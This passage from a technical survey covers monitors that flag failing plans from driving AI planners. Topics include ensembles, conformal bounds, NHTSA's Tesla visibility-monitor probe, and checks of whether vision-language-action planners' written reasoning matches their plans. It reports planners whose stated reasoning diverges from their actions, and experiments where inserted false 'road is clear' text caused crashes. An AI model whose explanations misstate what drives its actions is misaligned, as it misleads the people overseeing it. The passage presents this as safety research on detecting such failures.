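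A novelty monitor could flag harmless changes to a camera image as well as those that cause failures. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports an experiment with a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. The arm succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with unaltered images, but in only 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. When the colours were altered instead, it succeeded in all 100. It is odd that the arm did better with altered colours than with unaltered images, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, it makes sense that hiding part of the image would do more harm than changing its colours.

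Tools that warn about unfamiliar input are older than the planners discussed here. SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues published in 2020, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on normal driving, it rebuilt familiar views well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error served as a warning score. ThirdEye, published in 2022, looked for unusual attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the driving network. The researchers tested both tools in a simulator, on networks much simpler than UniAD or VAD.

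Later monitors mostly use the planner's internal features or outputs instead of the raw image, and learn from labelled failures where these exist. In 2023, Wiederer and colleagues compared density estimation with a monitor trained on errors, using a network that forecasts other vehicles' paths. As Advani and colleagues summarise it, density estimation was good at detecting new scenarios, while the trained monitor was better at predicting errors. The REDOUBT monitor for planners with object lists uses both. Combining them is sensible because a trained monitor's measured accuracy applies only to scenes like those in its test data, and a high novelty score is a sign that the current scene is different.

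### Asking the planner twice

Uncertainty methods compare several outputs for the same input. The method that takes the least compute uses dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of the numbers inside a network to zero so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, leaves it on, runs the same frame through the network several times and treats disagreement between the results as uncertainty.

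Xiong and colleagues tried this on UniAD. They computed the normal plan, to which the failure label applies, and then ran the planning stage four more times with a dropout rate of 10%. The risk score is the scatter of the four endpoints:

$$s=\operatorname{Var}(x_T)+\operatorname{Var}(y_T)$$

where $x_T$ and $y_T$ are the coordinates of the last waypoint. On nuScenes this reached an AUROC of 0.640 and an average precision of 0.12, where guessing would score 0.08. Ten runs instead of four raised the AUROC only to 0.667. In the NeuroNCAP simulator, with its staged emergencies, the AUROC was 0.504, though the interval is wide (0.405 to 0.626).

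A likely reason is that dropout acted only in the planning stage, so all the runs used the same bird's-eye-view features and the same list of agents. If UniAD has not detected a bus, every run plans without it and produces a similar path into it.

A deep ensemble compares separately trained networks, which takes more computation but can produce more varied answers. Xiong and colleagues trained five copies each of UniAD and VAD from different random starts, retraining only the later stages to save computing time. The UniAD copies differ in their motion forecasts and plans, while the VAD copies differ only in their plans. Both sets use the original planner's detections. They then tried four ways of turning the five results into a score, shown here with the overlap rule on the original planner for comparison.

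| Score | UniAD: AUROC | UniAD: average precision | VAD: AUROC | VAD: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the five endpoints | 0.599 | 0.11 | 0.627 | 0.13 |
| Average collision probability | 0.754 | 0.17 | 0.709 | 0.19 |
| Smallest predicted gap, reduced if the copies disagree | 0.780 | 0.17 | 0.747 | 0.21 |
| Share of copies whose plan fails the overlap rule | 0.815 | 0.43 | 0.700 | 0.30 |
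| Overlap rule, original planner only | 0.786 | 0.37 | 0.716 | 0.38 |

The best ensemble result on UniAD, 0.815, comes more from a collision rule than from uncertainty. Each copy in the ensemble checks its own plan against its own forecasts, and the copies then vote. The scatter of the endpoints, the only score in the table that measures disagreement alone, reached 0.599.

On VAD the vote did worse than the single rule. The five copies share one set of forecasts, so the vote mainly checks five other plans against the same boxes, while the failure label describes the original planner's plan. On UniAD the copies also forecast other road users differently, which makes averaging their votes more useful. Even there, RiskMonitor-G did clearly better, at 0.903, with a single run of one planner.

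### Several good plans can look like doubt

A monitor based on scatter can rank safe plans as far riskier than a collision. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide one-way street, and the car can pass it safely on either side. If two of four runs end 1.5 m to the left of centre and two end 1.5 m to the right, the sideways variance is 2.25 m², although all four plans are safe. With the undetected bus, the four endpoints might all lie within 10 cm of the centre line, so their variance would be at most 0.01 m².

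Averaging the plans would be even worse, because the mean of two paths that pass an obstacle on the left and two that pass it on the right goes straight into it.

Planners that assign probabilities to many candidate paths have the same difficulty. A planner that gives 50% to each side of the obstacle has low confidence in its choice but does not need to stop. Xiong and colleagues make a similar point about UniAD and VAD, which predict several possible paths for each road user. The spread of these paths measures how ambiguous that road user's movement is, while the risk of collision depends on whether any of them crosses the planned path.

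An ensemble of planners with candidate probabilities can separate an open choice from a real disagreement. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities from copy $m$, $\bar p$ their average over $M$ copies, and $H$ the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+D$$

The first term on the right is the average indecision within each copy, and $D$ is the disagreement between copies. If two copies each give 50% to the left and 50% to the right, the total is 1 bit and $D$ is 0. If one gives 95% to the left and the other gives 95% to the right, the total is still 1 bit, but $D$ is 0.71. The second case is more worrying because the copies make conflicting predictions for the same scene. UniAD outputs a single path, so the scatter of its endpoints mixes indecision with disagreement.

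Disagreement between the copies does not reveal mistakes they all share. The copies learn from the same recordings, and in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues they also use the same detections. A more direct remedy is to check where the candidate paths lead. The planner should not choose a path that hits a cyclist, but the spread of the paths does not matter if all the likely ones keep clear of other road users.

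### Conformal guarantees and the assumption behind them

None of these scores comes with a promise about how often it will be wrong. Conformal prediction can add one to almost any score, without assumptions about the network. It needs a calibration set of $n$ examples that played no part in training. The engineer computes the score for each, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes as the limit $q$ the score at position

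$$\left\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\right\rceil$$

The score of a new example then stays at or below $q$ with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

For a driving plan, the score could be the planner's largest error in forecasting any detected agent's position over the next three seconds. With 199 calibration scenes and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is the 190th smallest error. If this is 3 m and the engineer enlarges every predicted box by 3 m on all sides, all the detected agents will stay inside their enlarged boxes in at least 95% of new scenes. In those scenes, a plan that avoids the enlarged boxes is safe from those agents.

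A margin of 3 m is so cautious that a car could hardly pass oncoming traffic on a normal road without triggering an alarm. The guarantee also does not cover agents that the planner has not detected, because they have no box to enlarge.

The rate at which the bound holds is also an average over scenes. If 90% of scenes are quiet roads where the bound holds 99% of the time, and the rest are busy junctions, it can fail in 41% of the junctions and still hold in 95% of scenes overall. An engineer who cares about junctions has to calibrate on them separately, which takes more data.

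The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration scenes and the new scene were equally likely to appear in any order. Driving commonly violates this assumption in two ways. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so 199 frames from one drive contain far less information than 199 separate scenes. Conditions also change. If the calibration drives took place in clear weather and the forecasting errors double in fog, the 3 m limit no longer covers 95% of scenes, and the calculation does not show the problem. Some variants adjust the limit as outcomes come in, but a car can enter a fog bank before there are enough new outcomes to adjust it.

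Mahato and Ren describe the same two problems for robots, so they call their alarm threshold a calibration rule and don't claim that it guarantees safety. Their results also show that a low error rate per moment can still produce frequent warnings. They trained a monitor on OpenVLA's internal features and set the threshold so that 5% of the scores from undisturbed runs would exceed it. In those runs, warnings were active 2.6% of the time, but each attempt contained an average of 3.3 separate warnings. In a car that makes two plans a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per plan would mean six flagged plans a minute.

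The monitor itself was less reliable when conditions differed from those in training. Its AUROC was 0.972 with the black rectangle used in training, but 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead. Even the higher figure overstates the monitor's reliability, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting positions.

### When a camera fails

Fog, glare and broken cameras are unfamiliar conditions with an obvious link to danger, because they remove information the planner needs. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested UniAD and ST-P3, another camera-based end-to-end planner, under 24 such conditions, covering weather, lighting, image distortion and sensor failure.

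After a camera failure, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 detected many objects that did not exist. The two planners would need different safeguards. When UniAD's object list is empty, the overlap rule gives its plan a score of zero, the same as on an empty road. ST-P3's false detections would constantly trigger the rule's alarm or make the car brake unnecessarily.

RiskMonitor cannot score frames in which UniAD tracks no vehicle, and a camera failure would produce such frames. In a car, a sudden drop from twelve tracked vehicles to none should itself trigger an alarm. A few checks outside the planner would catch the crudest failures earlier, such as a camera that stops sending images, repeats the same image or sends only black ones.

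Gradual camera degradation is harder to recognise, because the planner can still output a tidy map and a smooth path. The thesis measures the resulting danger with a Total Risk score, which combines the time and distance to a possible incident with the severity of the impact. A predictor then uses the planner's intermediate outputs to estimate how far this risk has risen above its normal level. Outputs from the planner's early stages were the most informative.

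Predictors trained on severe conditions also worked in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. A team with a limited budget should therefore collect or simulate the worst conditions first. Like the monitors in the previous section, these predictors need training examples with known risk. The team can produce these easily by artificially adding fog or blocking a camera in any recording.

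### Tesla's visibility monitor

The main case from public roads concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a system to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls this a degradation detection system.

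NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency's opening document for the analysis, covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

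In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or warned only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Camera failure is so dangerous because the planner treats the road as clear while the monitor reports no problem with the camera's view.

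Tesla began developing an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, according to a second NHTSA document, which closed the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA did not know at that point when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

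NHTSA then asked detailed questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026). Many of them would suit any monitor in this field. NHTSA asks how many true and false alarms two versions of the monitor produced, which thresholds Tesla chose, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contained. It asks how long the monitor took to detect the obstruction after it first appeared, how much time passed between detection and the alert, and how long after the alert FSD handed over control. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether these changes led to more missed cases.

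NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers found.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 questions. On 6 August, the agency extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). These included the questions about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the attempts to reduce false alarms. The questions about alarm counts, detection times and the missing chime kept the August deadline. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall (Electrek, 2026). The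 agency had not yet concluded that the cars had a defect.

The documents are good evidence that a monitor in mass-produced cars can miss ordinary glare and dust, or detect them too late, but they do not show how often this happens. An investigation that starts from crashes rarely includes cases where a warning came in time and the driver took over. If the monitor had worked in 991 of 1,000 dangerous encounters with fog and glare, NHTSA could still have found the same nine crashes. The agency also believes that crashes could have been under-reported, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

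Late alerts matter as much as missed ones. A car at 30 m/s travels 30 m in the second after an alert, and a driver who has been trusting the system needs part of that time to look up. A correct alert counts fully under measures such as AUROC even if it comes half a second before impact.

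## Checking planners that put their reasoning into words

A vision-language-action planner writes a short text about the scene and the car's next manoeuvre, then outputs a plan. A monitor can compare the two without access to the planner's internal features or a collection of past failures. If the text describes a stop but the plan has the car accelerate, at least one of them is wrong.

### From images to a sentence to a plan

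NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a planner of this kind, which works in three stages:

1. An image encoder converts the pictures from two front cameras into tokens. The car's recent motion joins them in one sequence.
2. A language model processes this sequence and writes its reasoning, about 40 words and word fragments.
3. A second network, the decoder, starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion turn these into waypoints covering 6.4 seconds.

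The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the text. The decoder attends to the language model's stored features for the images and the car's motion as well as for the text, so the design allows the plan to follow the text but doesn't require it.

The planner learned to write from 700,000 video segments, each with a short explanation of the driving. Each explanation names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list. "Yield", for example, means slowing or stopping to give priority to particular road users. Human annotators or a language model wrote the explanations after seeing what the car did next. The planner therefore learns to imitate outsiders' accounts of a human driver's actions.

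### Turning text and plan into manoeuvres

Yu and colleagues built three consistency monitors for a later model, Alpamayo 1.5.

The simplest check uses rules. A dictionary of 200 phrases converts the planner's written reasoning into actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature convert its plan into actions from the same set. The plan passes only if it contains every action from the text, in the same order.

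The second monitor gives the text and a sample of the waypoints, with their speeds and accelerations, to a separate judge model. The judge scores how well the text matches the waypoints from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement), and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

The third, lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the plan's distance from the centre of its lane, taken from a detailed map. In one case, the text called for a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, while the plan ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The judge flagged this as a contradiction when it had only the waypoints. But the road curved right, and the car moved from 0.96 m right of its lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it. With the lane data, the judge accepted the plan.

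### "Yield" above a plan that keeps its speed

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) digitally added a cyclist to a road scene. Alpamayo 1.5 generated text stating that it would yield, but it planned to steer without slowing down.

In a made-up example, the planner's text is "Yield to the pedestrian entering the crosswalk", but its plan keeps the car at 8 m/s. The crosswalk is 24 m away, so the car reaches it in three seconds. Braking gently at 2 m/s² would have stopped the car within 16 m. The dictionary maps "yield" to slowing down, the thresholds classify the plan as "maintain speed", and the rule-based monitor raises an alarm. A judge should give the text and plan a 1 or 2.

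A slightly different plan could pass a more lenient check. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) allows several interpretations of both the text and the plan, and counts a match if any overlap. Under its rules, a drop in target speed from 8.0 to 7.9 m/s can count as either holding speed or slowing down. Such a plan would match "yield", although the car would reach the crosswalk at almost the same moment. The leniency makes sense at very low speeds, where a car can hardly slow down further.

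None of these checks measures where the pedestrian will be. If the pedestrian will have left the crosswalk before the car arrives, holding speed may be harmless. Yu and colleagues found a similar error with the text "Keep distance to the lead vehicle". One judge, which had no data on the gap to the vehicle in front, raised an alarm because the plan accelerated from 9.3 to 10.2 m/s. Human annotators considered the plan consistent and safe.

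### Detection and false alarms

Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on 150 pairs of text and plan from Alpamayo 1.5, which they ran in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. Human annotators first checked the texts and rejected 50 as unreliable. Most of these misdescribed the scene, for instance by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Only three of the eight texts about yielding passed.

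The table covers the 100 pairs with reliable text. In 26 of them the plan did not match the text, and nine plans were unsafe. The last row shows results for the alarm that goes off when a road user is within two seconds of travel. This alarm does not use the text.

| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matching pairs flagged (of 74) | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
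| Rules | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Waypoints, judge Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Lane-aware, judge Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Lane-aware, judge Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 |
| Two-second region | not applicable | not applicable | 4 | 33 |

Of the 25 alarms the best version raised, 21 were real mismatches, but only seven concerned unsafe plans, because many mismatches are harmless. With a smaller judge, waiting for two flagged plans in a row raised precision for mismatches from 58% to 88% but lowered recall from 88% to 60%.

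Speed restricts the choice of judge. Jev 1.14 outputs probabilities instead of text and takes 0.10 seconds per check, which roughly matches the planner's pace. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash writes out its reasoning and takes 3.75 seconds. By then, the car has carried out more than half of the plan, unless a newer one has replaced it.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on the road, where no annotator would discard unreliable text. Of all 150 plans, 17 were unsafe, so eight of them belonged to the 50 pairs that the annotators had set aside.

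### Text and plan can change together

Some researchers use changes in the planner's text as a warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or lighting changes to the camera images in 1,996 recorded scenes. When this changed the wording of Alpamayo-R1's text, the plan moved by an average of 21.8 m, compared with 4.1 m when the text stayed the same. Each figure combines the shifts of all 64 waypoints, and they correspond to roughly 2.7 m and 0.5 m per waypoint.

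This makes unstable text a useful sign of an unstable plan, but it does not show that the text changed the plan, because the degraded images could have changed both.

### Correct text above a swerving plan

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the plan depends on the reasoning. They trained vision-language models to drive on about 50,000 samples from the nuPlan dataset. Each prompt contained camera images and a text description of the car's current motion, past positions and navigation goal. The models wrote their reasoning before the plan.

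Their causal probe leaves the images unchanged and adds a false sideways velocity to the prompt, equal to a fraction $\delta$ of the car's speed $v$. If the plan followed the false value exactly, its endpoint after $T$ seconds would shift by

$$\delta\,v\,T$$

At 10 m/s, an offset of 10% would move the endpoint 3 m in three seconds. A planner that relied on the images and its reasoning should correct for most of this. Song and colleagues measured the actual shift in 300 scenes:

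| False sideways velocity, as a share of speed | Average shift of the endpoint | Shift relative to $\delta vT$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 10% | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

At 10%, the plan swerved more than twice as far as the false value alone would move the car. The plan from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model without special training for driving, shifted by 2.55 m at the same setting.

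A second probe mirrored the sideways part of the car's past positions, turning a drift to the left into a drift to the right. In every output inspected, the text still described the correct manoeuvre, such as a left turn, while the plan went the other way.

The probes show the ego-state shortcut in planners that put their reasoning into words. Leaving the motion data and navigation goal out of training reduced the closed-loop score from 92.4 to 79.2 out of 100. Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference (92.6), and neither did leaving out both the reasoning and the images (92.5).

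However, a planner should use its measured speed, so a strong reaction to a false measurement does not prove that the text has no influence. In a more direct test, they replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene and let the model continue to its plan. The closed-loop score fell only slightly, from 92.4 to 92.2.

### Editing the text of other planners

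A year later, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) objected in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that comparing models trained with and without reasoning cannot show how one particular model uses its text. This is a fair criticism of the training comparisons, but not of the experiment with replaced decisions, which edited the text of a single trained model.

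Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four published planners, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Any change of wording can disturb a plan slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Each $d$ is the distance between the new and original plans. If reversing the decision moves the plan by 0.8 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.6 m, only 0.2 m counts as an effect of meaning. In all four planners, this effect was small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is demanding, since a planner should react strongly to losing its cameras, but the finding agrees with the earlier result.

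Nguyen and colleagues found that the reasoning text had a stronger influence on the plan in Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty simulated road, they replaced this text with a warning about a car ahead. The distance covered in the first two seconds of the plan fell by only 0.39 m, but when they repeated the warning at every step of a closed-loop test, the car was 20 m behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

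Nguyen and colleagues then placed real obstacles in the simulation and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car crashed in all four runs with a pedestrian near the kerb, and in three of four with the pedestrian in the middle of the lane. It always stopped for a stopped car blocking the lane. When the planner wrote its own text, the car stopped for every obstacle. False text can cause a crash, at least when the obstacle is not visually prominent. Alpamayo 1.5 was not trained on this simulator's graphics, which probably weakened its vision and made it depend more on the text, so they treat the size of these effects as an upper bound.

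Their results for another planner, ORION, show that agreement between text and plan can be misleading. ORION's text and plan matched in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. Yet when they inserted a text that had accompanied braking, the shuffled version shortened the plan by 0.43 m and the original by 0.44 m. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. The text affected the plan, but not through its meaning. ORION's text and plan probably agree because both respond to the same images.

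### Training the plan to follow the text

Developers can reward a planner during training when its stated reasoning matches its plan. *Alpamayo-R1* describes using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives scores for them. One score is 1 if the text and plan match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Combining this score with a reward for good reasoning raised the consistency rate from 0.62 to 0.85. Rewarding good reasoning alone improved the explanations from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered consistency to 0.53.

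This training may also make the text more influential. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text's effects were three to five times stronger in Alpamayo 1.5, which had this training, than in the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which did not. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

Foutter and colleagues train their planner with rewards from a critic, Pinocchio, which checks that the description fits the scene, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the plan fits both the decision and the justification. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61% of outputs passed all the checks, compared with 43% after training on path error alone. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 m compared with 4.17 m. The same language model,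 Gemini, supplied the critic's training labels and graded the results, which may favour this method.

In 66 scenes with an artificially added hazard, the text and plan both responded correctly, and for the same reason, in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could pass every check without using the text to compute its path.

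### What an auditor can infer

A mismatch between a planner's text and its plan justifies an alarm. In the pairs that Yu and colleagues tested, 27% of the plans that contradicted reliable text were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched it. But a mismatch does not show which output is wrong. If the text mentions a pedestrian who does not exist, a plan that keeps the car's speed may be better than one that follows the text, so the next step is to check the scene with another detector.

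Agreement between a planner's text and its plan is weak evidence that the plan is safe. Yu and colleagues also collected 15 unsafe plans with reliable text, all from hazardous scenes, and five of the plans matched their text. A planner that misses a pedestrian can write "keep speed since the road is clear" and plan exactly that. Both a consistency monitor and the overlap rule would pass this plan.

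A convincing explanation does not identify the cause of a plan. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about which objects affect the car and how its behaviour would change without them. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in planning paths for the changed scenes.

After an incident, an engineer should therefore treat the planner's sentence as a hypothesis, just like a cause that a language model assigns to a crash afterwards. If the text was "keep speed since the road is clear", the engineer can replay the frame with a warning about the pedestrian instead, and compare the resulting plan with those produced by a paraphrase and a shuffled version. If only the warning makes the planner brake, the text's meaning can influence the plan in that scene. If the plan stays the same, the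 engineer has to look for the cause in the images, the motion data and the rest of the network.

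## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on an alarm

Every monitor described so far gives each plan a score. Before using one in a car, an engineer has to decide which scores should raise an alarm and how the car should respond. Both decisions depend on how often the monitor would interrupt a normal drive. Measures such as AUROC do not show this frequency.

### From frames to events

On nuScenes, the planners make a new plan every half second, and each plan covers three seconds. Up to six plans in a row can include the same collision, so a single hazard can produce six positive frames. A monitor that flags only the first of these frames gives almost three seconds' warning, and one that flags only the last gives half a second, but both catch one frame in six. Frame counts are also ambiguous for false alarms, since twelve false frames could be one six-second alarm or twelve separate interruptions.

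Xiong and colleagues therefore also count events. An alarm event is an unbroken run of flagged frames within a scene, and it is false if no failing plan occurs during the run or in the three seconds after it. A collision episode is an unbroken run of frames whose plans are labeled as failing. The monitor detects an episode if it raises an alarm at any time from three seconds before the episode starts until the episode ends.

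Under this definition, an alarm in the last frame of an episode counts even if it comes too late to brake. The label also includes passing within a metre of something, and the recorded car never carries out the plan, so an episode does not mean the car crashed. This helps explain why the four planners enter a new episode every 26 to 45 seconds on ordinary recordings.

The table shows what percentage of episodes RiskMonitor-G (which combines tokens with geometry) and the overlap rule each detect at three false-alarm rates.

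| Planner | 30 an hour: RiskMonitor-G | 30 an hour: rule | 60 an hour: RiskMonitor-G | 60 an hour: rule | 120 an hour: RiskMonitor-G | 120 an hour: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 52.7 | 38.7 | 68.8 | 67.7 | 83.9 | 75.1 |
| VAD | 33.6 | 31.3 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 70.9 | 48.1 |
| GenAD | 47.8 | 42.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 77.4 | 67.2 |
| SparseDrive | 54.0 | 44.2 | 58.4 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 70.0 |

RiskMonitor-G detects 33.6% to 54.0% of the episodes with a false alarm every two minutes, and 70.9% to 83.9% with one every 30 seconds. Few drivers would tolerate either false-alarm rate. The learned monitor's advantage over the rule is statistically significant at only four of the twelve points in the table, partly because there are only 67 to 115 episodes per planner.

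Counting false alarms as events can be misleading, because lowering the threshold can merge two neighbouring alarms into one. The count then falls even though the alarm is on for longer. A monitor that flags every frame produces only one event per scene. Xiong and colleagues guard against this by lowering the threshold only until the false-alarm rate first reaches the target. Reporting the share of driving time spent under alarm would also reveal the problem.

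### What 50 minutes of driving can show

The nuScenes validation recordings contain 50 minutes of driving, too little to test for the low false-alarm rates a usable car would need. Suppose false alarms occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

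A monitor that raised no false alarms in the 50 minutes could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 an hour. Supporting a claim of less than one an hour takes at least three hours of driving without a false alarm, or about 4.7 hours if one occurs. Supporting a claim of less than one in 100 hours takes at least 300 hours.

These are minimum figures, because false alarms cluster. Three hours of driving on one motorway on a dry afternoon provide far less information than three hours spread over many roads and conditions. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that rates such as one an hour need much longer logs, and do not claim that their monitor is ready for use in a car.

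### Choosing the threshold on separate scenes

For the table above, Xiong and colleagues set each threshold on the validation recordings themselves. This is a fair way to compare monitors at equal false-alarm rates, but it does not test how a threshold fixed in advance would perform. To test that, a team has to choose the threshold on one set of scenes and measure the results on another.

They did this for their tests in NeuroNCAP, which simulates staged emergencies. Its scenarios come from 14 recorded scenes, which they divided into five groups. Each group served once as the test set, while one other group was used to choose the threshold and the remaining three to train the monitor. Dividing by scene matters because the same street can appear in several scenarios. Scene 0103, for example, appears in all three scenario types, so a random split of the runs would have let the monitor train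 on a street that was also used to test it.

The threshold in each round was the one that maximised Youden's J, the share of failures caught minus the share of safe plans flagged. The resulting thresholds for RiskMonitor-G ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. One threshold-setting group consisted of a single scene, and in that case the chosen threshold caught only 44% of the failures while flagging 14% of the safe plans. Fourteen scenes are evidently too few to settle on a threshold.

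Youden's J also contains a hidden assumption about costs. Let $p$ be the share of plans that fail, $r$ the share of failures caught and $f$ the share of safe plans flagged. If a missed failure costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the average cost per plan is

$$C_m\,p\,(1-r)+C_f\,(1-p)\,f$$

Maximising $r-f$ minimises this cost only if $C_m p=C_f(1-p)$. If half the plans fail, as in NeuroNCAP, this means a miss costs the same as a false alarm. If one plan in 1,000 fails, it means a miss costs 999 times as much. In the best of the five groups, the threshold flagged 6.1% of the safe plans, which at two plans a second would be about 440 flagged safe plans an hour. The rate could well be lower on quiet roads, but a team would have to measure it there and state the costs it assigns to a miss and a false alarm.

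Xiong and colleagues keep the same grouping when they calculate error margins, by resampling whole scenes. They draw 2,000 random sets of scenes and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. When they compare two monitors, they compute the difference within each draw, so a hard scene affects both monitors. For the event counts, they use the same threshold in every draw, so the error margins leave out the uncertainty in choosing it.

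### Braking in NeuroNCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) uses scenarios in which the car will collide after about four seconds if it holds its speed and steering. All other moving road users were removed, and one stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle was placed in the car's way. There are no pedestrians, because the renderer can only move rigid objects.

RiskMonitor-G ranks UniAD's plans about as well here as on nuScenes, with an AUROC of 0.872. At the threshold that catches half the failures, 95% of its alarms are correct, but half of all plans in this test are failures. The overlap rule has an AUROC of 0.798, which is not significantly different from RiskMonitor-G's with so few scenes.

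Xiong and colleagues then used the alarms to stop the car. When a score reaches the threshold, the car stops following UniAD's plan, brakes at up to 6 m/s², and stays stopped until the run ends. Each version drove 1,000 runs, and the table gives the percentage that ended in a collision. The last row is NeuroNCAP's baseline, which brakes when UniAD detects an object in a corridor ahead. Its figures come from Ljungbergh and colleagues' original runs.

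| Version | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD alone | 36.6 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| Braking with RiskMonitor-G | 0.6 | 55.6 | 14.8 | 23.7 |
| Braking with RiskMonitor-T | 6.0 | 43.6 | 30.0 | 26.5 |
| Braking with the overlap rule | 1.4 | 81.6 | 16.8 | 33.3 |
| Corridor baseline | 9.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |

Braking on an alarm clearly helps in these scenarios, but for stationary and crossing vehicles the overlap rule, which needs no training, prevents nearly as many collisions as RiskMonitor-G. The learned monitors' advantage comes from the head-on runs, where RiskMonitor-T, the version that uses only tokens, does best. Those runs come from just five scenes, and Xiong and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the collision rates, so it is uncertain which learned monitor is better.

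### Why head-on collisions remain

An ego vehicle that stops is still in the path of an oncoming car. Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s and are 80 m apart, four seconds from a collision. If the ego vehicle brakes at once, it stops after about 10 m. The other car covers the remaining 70 m and hits it at 10 m/s instead of a closing speed of 20 m/s, three seconds later than without braking. Ljungbergh and colleagues point out that only steering avoids such a collision completely.

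The monitors nevertheless prevented some head-on collisions by braking, probably because the oncoming car crosses the lane at an angle in some runs and misses a car that stops early enough. That would also explain why the overlap rule helps so little here, since it cannot raise an alarm until the predicted boxes overlap within the three seconds the plan covers.

A collision rate also gives no credit for a slower impact. NeuroNCAP's own score does:

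$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}5 & \text{without a collision}\\ 4\max(0,\,1-v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the car does nothing. The collision in the example scores 2. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reported that the planner VaVAM averaged 2.38 in head-on scenarios, the best result at the time.

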